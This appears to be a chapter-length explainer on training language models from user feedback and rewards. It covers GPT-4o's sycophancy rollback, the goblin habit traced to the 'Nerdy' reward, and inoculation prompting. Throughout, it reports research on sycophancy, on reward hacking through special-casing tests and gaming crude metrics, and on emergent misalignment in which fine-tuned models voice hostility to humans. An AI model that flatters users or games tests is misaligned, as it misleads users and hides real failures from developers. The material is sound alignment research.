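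Overgeneralization can also start in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on customer service and similar tasks, some of which required it to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers made these questions less frequent by adding two penalties to the model's preference reward, one for unnecessary content and one for withholding an answer.

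### Learning from what users say next

Users also correct models in ordinary conversations, without meaning to train them. Researchers were using such corrections as training data by 2024, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 test new ways to do so. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat as new attempts that included feedback. In their method, a model rewrites the criticised answer, and the rewrite and the original form a preference pair. The method also adds a summary of the user's past preferences to the prompt, so that the model can learn that an answer suits this user without generalising to all users.

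Before training, Jin and colleagues discard any rewrite that a reward model scores below the original. When a user's correction and the reward model conflict, they therefore follow the reward model. They found such filtering essential because the data are noisy.

Automated scores can miss real improvements. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models improve answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. In the cases where only the version with feedback fixed the problem, a strong model acting as judge preferred that version 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

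The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automated check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human annotators. The check agreed well with annotators in a second experiment, where the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In that experiment, the judge chose correctly in 55% of the large model's cases and 81% of the small model's.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on answers rewritten to address users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. In one comparison, a reward model scored answers written with the complaint in view higher than answers written from scratch only 19% of the time. The figure was 48% when the reward model was also given the complaint.

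Praise is riskier to learn from. Liu and colleagues noticed that users often praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, sometimes to encourage it to go further. A system that reinforced every praised answer would learn to comply with such requests, against the developer's norm.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. They show the model the user's next message *o* and measure how this changes the probability of each token *y*ᵢ it has already written:

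$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

*y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the earlier tokens of the answer. Training makes tokens with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. In the paper's example, a user asks for "YES or NO", gets a full sentence, and complains. If, to use invented figures, the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.8 to 0.9 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.6 to 0.05, their *A*ᵢ values are +0.12 and −2.5. The correction therefore mainly affects the comma, where the answer went wrong.

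After Qwen3-8B was trained on 14,000 conversations, its win rate on a standard test of chat quality rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The probabilities barely changed when the next message was unrelated. In a simulation, the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 messages, and the model soon followed the new ones. When the new preferences were compatible with the old, it kept both. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. Standard benchmarks also can't show whether a lesson has spread to near-scope prompts.

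In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared demonstrations, rewards and corrections on reasoning problems. A step-by-step critique of the model's own attempt improved accuracy by 5.3 points more than a reference solution did, and by 16.1 points more than a right-or-wrong reward. The critique changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. All three signals agreed about what counted as correct, so the result shows that the critique carried more usable information, but not whether it would prevail if the signals conflicted.

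### When ratings and rankings disagree

A teacher can also give conflicting signals when only the form of the question changes. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single answers on a scale of 1 to 7, and separately asked which of two answers was better. They checked whether the higher-rated answer was also preferred. By the figures in their tables, the two formats disagreed on 59% of pairs for human annotators and 58% for GPT-3.5.

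Most of these conflicts were mild. In 45% of the human comparisons, one format produced a tie and the other a preference, while in 14% the two preferences were reversed. When both formats produced a preference, they agreed about two-thirds of the time. The conflicts also tended to involve answers of similar quality, for which a seven-point scale may be too coarse.

Some of the conflict in the human judgements may be ordinary disagreement between annotators, because the rating and the ranking may have come from different people. GPT-3.5 gave both kinds of judgement, so its 58% conflict rate is better evidence of inconsistency within a single teacher.

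The evaluation format also affected which training method appeared to work better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. Human judges compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When the judges ranked answers, the rankings-based system improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings-based one by 5.3. When they rated answers, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively, so the two methods looked nearly equal.

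### Norm, taste, haste or local need

Before training on an edit, a developer has to decide whether it expresses a norm. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to label whether each piece of feedback in real chats should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model labeled 47.9% of the feedback as applying to everyone, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of its labels. One of the researchers' examples of feedback that should not apply to everyone is a user asking for a pasta recipe and then saying it should be vegan.

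Taste can be hard to recognise because many people may share it. Among 5,000 WildChat users, Jin and colleagues found that 50% preferred expansive answers and 36% preferred concise ones. Training on everyone's edits would treat the larger group's taste as a standard. Some users also wanted detailed steps in mathematics but quick takeaways in everyday advice, so even one person's edits may not reflect a single preference about length.

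Edits made in real work can also reflect haste. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians edited nearly every draft they used, and the drafts were generally longer than the replies clinicians wrote themselves. Clinicians may write shorter replies because shorter replies are better for patients, or because clinicians have little time to write. Researchers often measured the editing by edit distance, which counts trimming a polite sentence the same as removing a medical error of the same length.

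Comparing several editors helps identify individual taste, but it can't rule out haste if they all work under the same pressure. The refund company could instead show the supervisor the sofa draft again, with a $20 lamp in place of the sofa and no queue of customers waiting. If the supervisor leaves the promise in, the original deletion was probably about large orders. If the supervisor deletes it again, the norm probably covers small orders too, and the untouched drafts in the log are poor evidence of approval.

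## Two ChatGPT failures traced to reward signals

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer is much easier to collect than a user's edits to a draft, but it records only approval or disapproval, not which words were wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. A year later, OpenAI explained why its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures, a less harmful habit. It traced the habit to a reward for an optional personality called "Nerdy".

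### What OpenAI wrote and what users liked

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 11 April, two weeks before the update, has a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". It requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question and whichever side the user takes. When users ask for a critique, the assistant should be a "firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise". The Model Spec also prohibits white lies.

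In one of the document's examples, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Telling him that she surely will is a violation. The approved reply says that nobody can predict this and offers to help him think it through. In another example, a user wants an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional syllable pattern. The approved and violating replies both praise the poem warmly, but only the approved one mentions the syllables.

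A thumbs rating is a poor guide to either distinction. The man hoping for forgiveness may well prefer the false reassurance, and the poet may like both replies equally. So the ratings can favour flattery even if no user wants a flatterer in general. (OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.)

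### How the update passed its tests

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company follows supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on several rewards at once. The rewards cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users, and their weights shape the model's final behaviour.

The April update added the thumbs reward and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

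The odds formula for RLHF shows how changes that each look harmless can have a large combined effect. Suppose the reference model flatters in 20% of its replies, β is 0.1, and the combined rewards score a flattering reply 0.4 lower than a candid one. The ideal policy then flatters in 0.5% of replies. Suppose three changes each raise the relative score of flattery by 0.15. One change alone increases the share to 2%, which a tester could easily miss, but all three increase it to 29%. These figures are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights or scores.

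OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, point out that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

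The company also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the new model's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. Engineers had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so good thumbs ratings were expected and were not an independent check on the new reward.

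OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers who talked to the model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. However, employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In either case, OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

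The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. That night, engineers tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

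Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, from late March, was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

A reward introduced in April can't have caused flattery in March. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement after the rollback, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of how the company teaches its models, so OpenAI may already have been using ratings in some other form. Or the March flattery may have had a different cause.

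OpenAI promised to change its reviews. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy to the release process, and planned to give hands-on testers more influence and release some updates to volunteers first. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not commit in either statement to dropping thumbs ratings as a reward.

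### How preference training can amplify agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a reward will make a model agree more often with users who are wrong. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let *p* be the share of the reference model's answers that endorse it. Under the ideal RLHF policy, the share *p*\* satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{mean of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{mean of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over correcting answers}}$$

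where *r* is the reward and both means are over the reference model's answers. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the β here.) Agreement increases exactly when the last fraction is greater than 1. If the reference model almost never agrees with the false belief, *p* is close to zero and a moderate reward for agreement has little effect.

Because of the exponential, a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose the reference model agrees with the user half the time. Its corrections all score 1, while 90% of its agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10%, which are especially charming, score 2. Agreeing answers therefore average only 0.2. At β = 1, training reduces agreement to 38%, but at β = 0.2 it increases agreement to 94%, because the policy concentrates on the charming answers. A company could therefore confirm that honest answers earn a higher average reward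 and still end up with a model that flatters users if it optimizes harder.

To see how common this is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

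They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, the model agreed more often on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the rest. The reward can reduce sycophancy on most questions but increase it on a large minority, and an average over all questions may hide the increase.

The bias in the reward must come from the raters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are likely to hold any misconceptions those questions contain. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's users do rate answers to their own questions.

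Evidence from existing preference data is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much the answers in three datasets agreed with users' claims. The preferred answer usually agreed with the user no more than the rejected one did. When the two differed, the preferred answer was more often the one that agreed more. The table gives this lead in percentage points.

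| Dataset | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some preference for agreement is healthy, since users are often right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from competing models. These voters resemble ChatGPT's users more than paid annotators do. But the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the type of rater may not be the cause of the difference.

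Preference training can also increase sycophantic agreement without any examples of it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that when users objected to a correct answer, OLMo-3-7B, an open model, abandoned it 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The DPO data contained no examples of a model giving in to a user who was wrong.

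The researchers traced much of the increase to which models had written the answers. In half of the data, a large model had written every preferred answer and a small model every rejected one. The large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels produced 0.6%. SFT on the preferred answers caused less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two models' answers mattered more than the preferred answers alone. Removing the examples that seemed most responsible had little effect because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset.

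Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. They rarely dropped a correct answer because the user objected, but models often did so after SFT. In one family of models, DPO then made this less common.

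*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 741 versions of models from 30 lines of development. In most lines, models gave in to users before any post-training, and later stages raised or lowered the average rate. This seems to contradict the finding about objections, but the two studies used different tests. Yao and colleagues mainly used factual questions and the model's own answers, whereas Huang and Cai supplied a moral verdict for the model to defend. Huang and Cai also found that the preference stage largely determined which questions a finished model gave in on, so two models with the same average rate can fail on quite different questions.

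None of these researchers examined the GPT-4o update. Their results make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they also suggest that the preference data needn't have looked flattering and that some of the tendency may have been there earlier. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, which supports OpenAI's suspicion about memory.

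### The Nerdy reward

In its first statement on flattery, OpenAI announced that users would be able to choose among several personalities, because one default couldn't suit everybody. It later offered one called Nerdy, whose system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". A training reward encouraged the model to play this role well.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI discovered the habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked that the search include creature words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

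Mentions of creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and this time the company looked at where they appeared. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was nearly 80 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explains part of the difference, since it includes an instruction to use playful language, but it has no instruction to mention goblins.

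OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The Nerdy reward tended to score those answers higher than the others in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Because the answers were to the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks both inviting creatures and getting high scores. But the comparison doesn't show that the word itself raised the score, because answers with goblins may also have been funnier in other ways.

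The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in answers given without it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training, and found that they were much rarer without it but rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% of other answers.

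That is roughly what one would expect if training had changed something both kinds of conversation share. Raising the model's internal score for "goblin" by the same amount everywhere multiplies the word's odds by the same factor. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, have since produced similar spread in smaller models by fine-tuning them on goblin-filled answers. OpenAI describes no training run without the Nerdy reward, so some other reward may have favoured creatures in ordinary conversations.

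### From reward to demonstration

Developers often reuse a model's own answers as training material, since these are plentiful and often good. OpenAI describes how this could have kept the goblins going:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training.
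4. Some of these answers become examples for SFT.
5. SFT makes the word more likely still.

At the fourth step, an answer that the reward model had scored for its nerdiness in a Nerdy conversation becomes a demonstration. The model is then trained to imitate the whole answer, including the word "goblin". If the example no longer includes the Nerdy prompt, nothing limits the imitation to that personality. OpenAI hasn't said whether its examples kept their prompts.

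Imitation alone doesn't make a habit grow, since SFT only matches how often the habit appears in the examples. To keep growing over several generations, the habit has to be favoured again in each one. Suppose a reward triples the odds that a goblin appears in an answer, and each new model begins by imitating the previous model's answers. Starting from 1%, the rate rises to 3%, 8% and 21% over three generations. If each model instead began from fresh human examples at 1%, the rate after the reward would be 3% every time.

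Reuse also disables the KL penalty as a safeguard. Once SFT has taught the reference model to mention goblins, the penalty no longer discourages mentioning them and even makes the habit harder to train away later.

The same thing could happen to the refund company. If it added the assistant's highest-rated replies to its 100 transcripts, the transcripts would gradually come to match the ratings. Someone who later compared the two would find that the demonstrations and rewards supported the same norm, but this would be because the raters' opinion had entered the data twice.

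OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. A wider search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were justified. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, but it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy personality. This fits the idea that the habit carried over through the SFT data. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

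### Removing the creatures

Mentions of goblins and gremlins by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. The drop shows how much the personality's prompt had contributed, but retiring it didn't change the model. To prevent the habit in future models, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out training data containing creature words. Both changes mattered because the recycled examples would have stayed in the training data without the filter, and the reward could have produced new ones.

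Goblins are easier to filter out than flattery because a search can find the word "goblin". The agreement that Blank and colleagues studied had no such marker. But a word list can still miss the wider habit. If the reward had favoured whimsical comparisons in general, a model without goblins might produce comparisons to other creatures or objects. Google DeepMind has also found that deleting examples of an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. OpenAI's account, published in April 2026, gives no results for a model trained after both changes.

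GPT-5.5 was too far along for either remedy, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of six named creatures and all other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction is a verbal correction that doesn't change the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that removes it for users who want the goblin references back.

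### How the two failures differ

The GPT-4o failure happened within one channel, where several rewards scored the same answers and their weights determined whether training favoured candour or flattery. By contrast, OpenAI mentions no reward that discouraged the creature metaphors, such as those about goblins. The metaphors spread first from one personality to the whole model, and then apparently from one model to the next.

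OpenAI could undo the April update in about a day by restoring an older model, although that model had its own faults. Restoring an older model would not have helped with GPT-5.5, because its training examples already contained the goblin habit. The flattery was obvious to users within a weekend, but the goblins took months to trace, partly because a single goblin in an answer is harmless and even charming.

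OpenAI's evidence is stronger for the goblins, which it could count, than for the flattery. Its public explanation of the GPT-4o update is an "early assessment", and OpenAI has released no measurements to support it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which teams examined the update's components and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, but the account doesn't include how the teams established this.

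| Claim | Evidence OpenAI has published | A more direct test |
|---|---|---|
| The new signals weakened the reward that restrained flattery | None beyond its own assessment | Repeat the update without the thumbs reward |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Higher scores for creature answers to the same tasks | Replace only the creature in an answer and score it again |
| Nerdy training spread the habit to other conversations | Nearly proportional growth with and without the prompt | Train a copy without the Nerdy reward |
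| Recycled answers reinforced the habit | Many creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data | Train copies with and without those examples |

Most of these tests require a new training run, which is expensive for a model of this size. Replacing the creature in an answer and scoring it again requires only the old reward model. If an answer about a "little goblin" in the code lost its scoring advantage when the goblin became a "little fault", the word itself would be the cause. If the score stayed the same, something else about those answers had raised it, and filtering out creature words would not address the cause.

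## Training examples whose instructions contradict or explain them

OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward under only one system prompt, but the goblins spread to conversations without it. In October 2025, two groups of researchers reported that an instruction can help keep a bad habit from spreading. They added an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to training examples that showed it, and the trained models then showed less of it when later prompts didn't ask for it. In related experiments, removing an instruction before training or having the model give better reasons for its actions also changed what the model learned, even when the actions in the examples were equally good.

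### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

The researchers call their technique inoculation prompting. Suppose the refund company wants its assistant to learn the friendly tone of the 100 transcripts but not the early promises in 80 of them. It could add "Promise the refund before checking the order" to the prompts of those 80, run SFT as usual, and leave the instruction out once the assistant is in use. The 80 demonstrations still break the norm, but the added instruction now explains why.

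In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on two habits that are easy to count. They fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one copy with an instruction to respond in Spanish, another with an instruction to use capitals, and a third with a neutral instruction. The table shows how the three copies answered when the prompt asked only for a helpful and concise assistant.

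| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Use capitals | 0% | 96% |

The copy with the neutral instruction learned both habits together, so it rarely showed just one. Each of the other two mostly learned the habit that its instruction didn't mention, although no training example showed that habit alone. But the result depends on the test prompt. When the researchers dropped the request to be concise, the share of answers in English capitals fell from 75% to 35%.

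Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the technique to cheating. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every training solution passed this test by returning the expected value instead of solving the problem. The researchers counted a new solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests.

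Ordinary SFT on examples of cheating taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts included an instruction such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", the model cheated less and solved more problems than after ordinary SFT. Wichers and colleagues tried four such instructions. With two of them, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although every example was a cheat. They think it still learned correct Python and how to follow instructions from these examples. When half of the examples were honest, the model solved more problems than before training with all four instructions.

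An instruction to write a general solution, added only after training, helped less than any of the four. Irrelevant instructions during training, such as a ban on the programming language C#, also did much worse. The benefit therefore comes from naming the bad behaviour during training, not from any difference between training and test prompts.

### Why the instruction weakens the lesson

Training changes a model only as far as the examples differ from what it would have done anyway. If an instruction already makes the model cheat, an example of cheating has little left to teach. Wichers and colleagues turn this idea into a rough formula:

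$$\text{change without the instruction} = k\,(T_{\text{examples}} - T_{\text{instructed}})$$

Here *T*_examples is how often the examples show the behaviour, and *T*_instructed is how often the untrained model shows it when given the instruction. The factor *k* is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

Suppose the refund assistant promises first in 10% of its replies before training, compared with 80% of the replies in the transcripts, and *k* is 1. All the figures in this table are invented.

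| Instruction during training | Promises first with the instruction, before training | Change in training | Promises first without the instruction, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | +70 points | 80% |
| "Use correct punctuation" | 10% | +70 points | 80% |
| "Promise the refund first", often obeyed | 75% | +5 points | 15% |
| "Promise the refund first", nearly always obeyed | 90% | −10 points | 0% |

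In the last row, the instruction makes the assistant behave worse than it does in the transcripts, so imitating the transcripts is an improvement. A similar conclusion follows from the SFT loss. When there are two kinds of reply, the push towards promising first is proportional to the share of examples that promise first minus the model's current probability of doing so. That difference is 0.70 without an instruction and 0.05 in the third row.

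Wichers and colleagues tested the formula by measuring how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training and comparing this with how well the instruction protected the model. The correlation was 0.90 in a task where restaurant reviews contained a misleading cue, and 0.69 for rude replies on Reddit. It was 0.57 for cheating by another model, Mixtral, and also 0.57 for agreeing with users' wrong answers in mathematics.

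Tan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by creating an association. They first taught a model to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt, and it continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first step, the same German examples made it answer in German as Bob too. The Alice prompt therefore kept the German training from affecting Bob's answers only when the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. In a similar experiment with capital letters instead of German, the Alice prompt had a weaker effect.

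One of Wichers and colleagues' own results doesn't fit the formula. Before training, Qwen 2 didn't follow any of the instructions to cheat, so the instructions should have had no effect, but they still protected the model. Perhaps it learned to follow instructions early in training and the protection began then, but the researchers didn't test this.

The wording of the instruction also matters in ways that are hard to foresee. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to agree with users' mistakes, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Training with instructions to praise the user reduced the model's praise but did not make it less likely to accept wrong answers. An instruction can therefore affect the behaviour it names without changing the behaviour that the developer cares about.

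Inoculation can also suppress a trait the developer wants. In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues trained on responses that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training prevented the model from learning to be brief and left nearly all of the playfulness. When the responses were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already brought out both. If quick promises and a friendly tone go together in the same way, inoculating the refund assistant against the promises could make it less friendly.

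### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

An instruction can also limit how far a lesson spreads to other subjects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated conversations, for example by expressing hostility to humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with GPT-4.1 using three sets of training examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks with easily gamed scores, and a new set of odd tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They measured misalignment by asking eight open questions 100 times each and having another model grade the answers.

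Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three datasets. This suggests the developer may not have to describe the exact fault in the data. The prompt does need to describe it in some way, though, because a sentence that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, while a nearly identical one that didn't mention them failed.

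The trained models still wrote insecure code, even without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction explained the apparent malice in the examples but not the habit of writing bad code. The models therefore followed the demonstrations in situations like those in training, and the instruction changed only how they behaved elsewhere.

Inoculation leaves some of the wider misbehaviour in place, too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code with the malicious-assistant instruction. Under several harmless system prompts, the model gave misaligned answers to the same kind of open questions. Tan and colleagues had already found that a prompt about writing code could bring the behaviour back. (Their introduction gives this prompt as "You write insecure code" and their later analysis as "You write secure code". Only the second would be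 very surprising.)

As with corrections, it is unclear how widely the lesson applies, because the training examples don't show which other prompts count as similar. A developer who tested only with the default prompt would conclude that the problem was gone.

Explanations in ordinary language have the same weakness. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment if the user in each example asks for the code for educational purposes. When Tan and colleagues retested models trained on such examples with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models gave misaligned answers a small part of the time. The original GPT-4.1 gave none under that prompt, so the prompt alone didn't cause them.

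Inoculation also has practical drawbacks. The developer must know about the unwanted behaviour in advance. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, training with the instruction made the model more likely to misbehave when asked. Preliminary tests suggested that the protection may weaken as training continues, perhaps because the model gradually loses its original understanding of the instruction.

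### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Under inoculation, the training prompt encourages worse behaviour than later prompts do. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) did the reverse by collecting answers under a prompt that encouraged cheating, then removing that prompt before training.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems that each came with several tests, one of which was wrong, so a model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. The system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest solutions, checking the data by hand and with an automated judge. This left 146 examples, all with a correct outcome.

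Training GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the encouraging prompt made it cheat more than before on new problems of the same kind, while leaving the prompt in made it cheat less.

The harmful part was probably the reasoning before the code. Half of the answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to return the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected the wrong result, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote the correct solution.

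Reward and demonstration disagree within that example. The filter worked like a reward of 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a cheat, based only on the code. But SFT trained the model to imitate the whole answer, in which two lines of code follow nearly 150 words of reasoning about how to satisfy a faulty test.

The difference between the examples and the model's usual behaviour helps to explain the result. Without the encouraging prompt, GPT-4o-mini presumably thinks about the tests less often than the examples do, so training increases that kind of reasoning. It also seldom cheats, so there is little cheating for the honest endings to reduce. Honest endings should matter more in a model that already cheats a lot, and the researchers found this when they trained other models on the same examples. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had high rates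 to begin with.

Even in those two models, removing the prompt led to more cheating than leaving it in. The whole effect is therefore unlikely to come from subliminal learning, in which hidden patterns in a model's outputs influence other models, usually copies of the same one. Hidden patterns may still explain why GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the examples, was affected most.

The post's most striking claim is that training on honest examples without the prompt that encouraged cheating produced nearly as much cheating as "standard" training on examples that all cheated. The claim is weaker than it sounds because, as one commenter objected, the standard training kept that prompt. By the logic of inoculation, the prompt would have reduced how much the model learned to cheat from the examples. When the researchers also removed the prompt from the cheating examples, those examples had the largest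 effect.

Nobody had yet trained a model on the code without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of whether the reasoning caused the effect. Azarbal agreed in the comments that this would be very informative. The researchers say the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today. Still, it shows that a perfect filter on outcomes is not always enough. The refund company could make a similar mistake if it kept only transcripts in which the agent checked the order, but those transcripts included private notes such as "Could just promise it and close the ticket".

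### Changing the instruction when there is a reward

Neither inoculation paper tested reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an instruction to cheat will also produce more cheating for the reward to reinforce.

To avoid this, developers can use one prompt when the model writes its answers and a different one when it learns from them. *Recontextualization mitigates specification gaming* (2025), by some of the same researchers, tested this on tasks in which users said how they would score the result, for example by counting keywords. A judge scored 50 answers by GPT-4.1 mini according to the user's crude measure, and the model then trained on the highest-scoring one. This normally taught it to game such measures, but changing the instruction before training prevented that.

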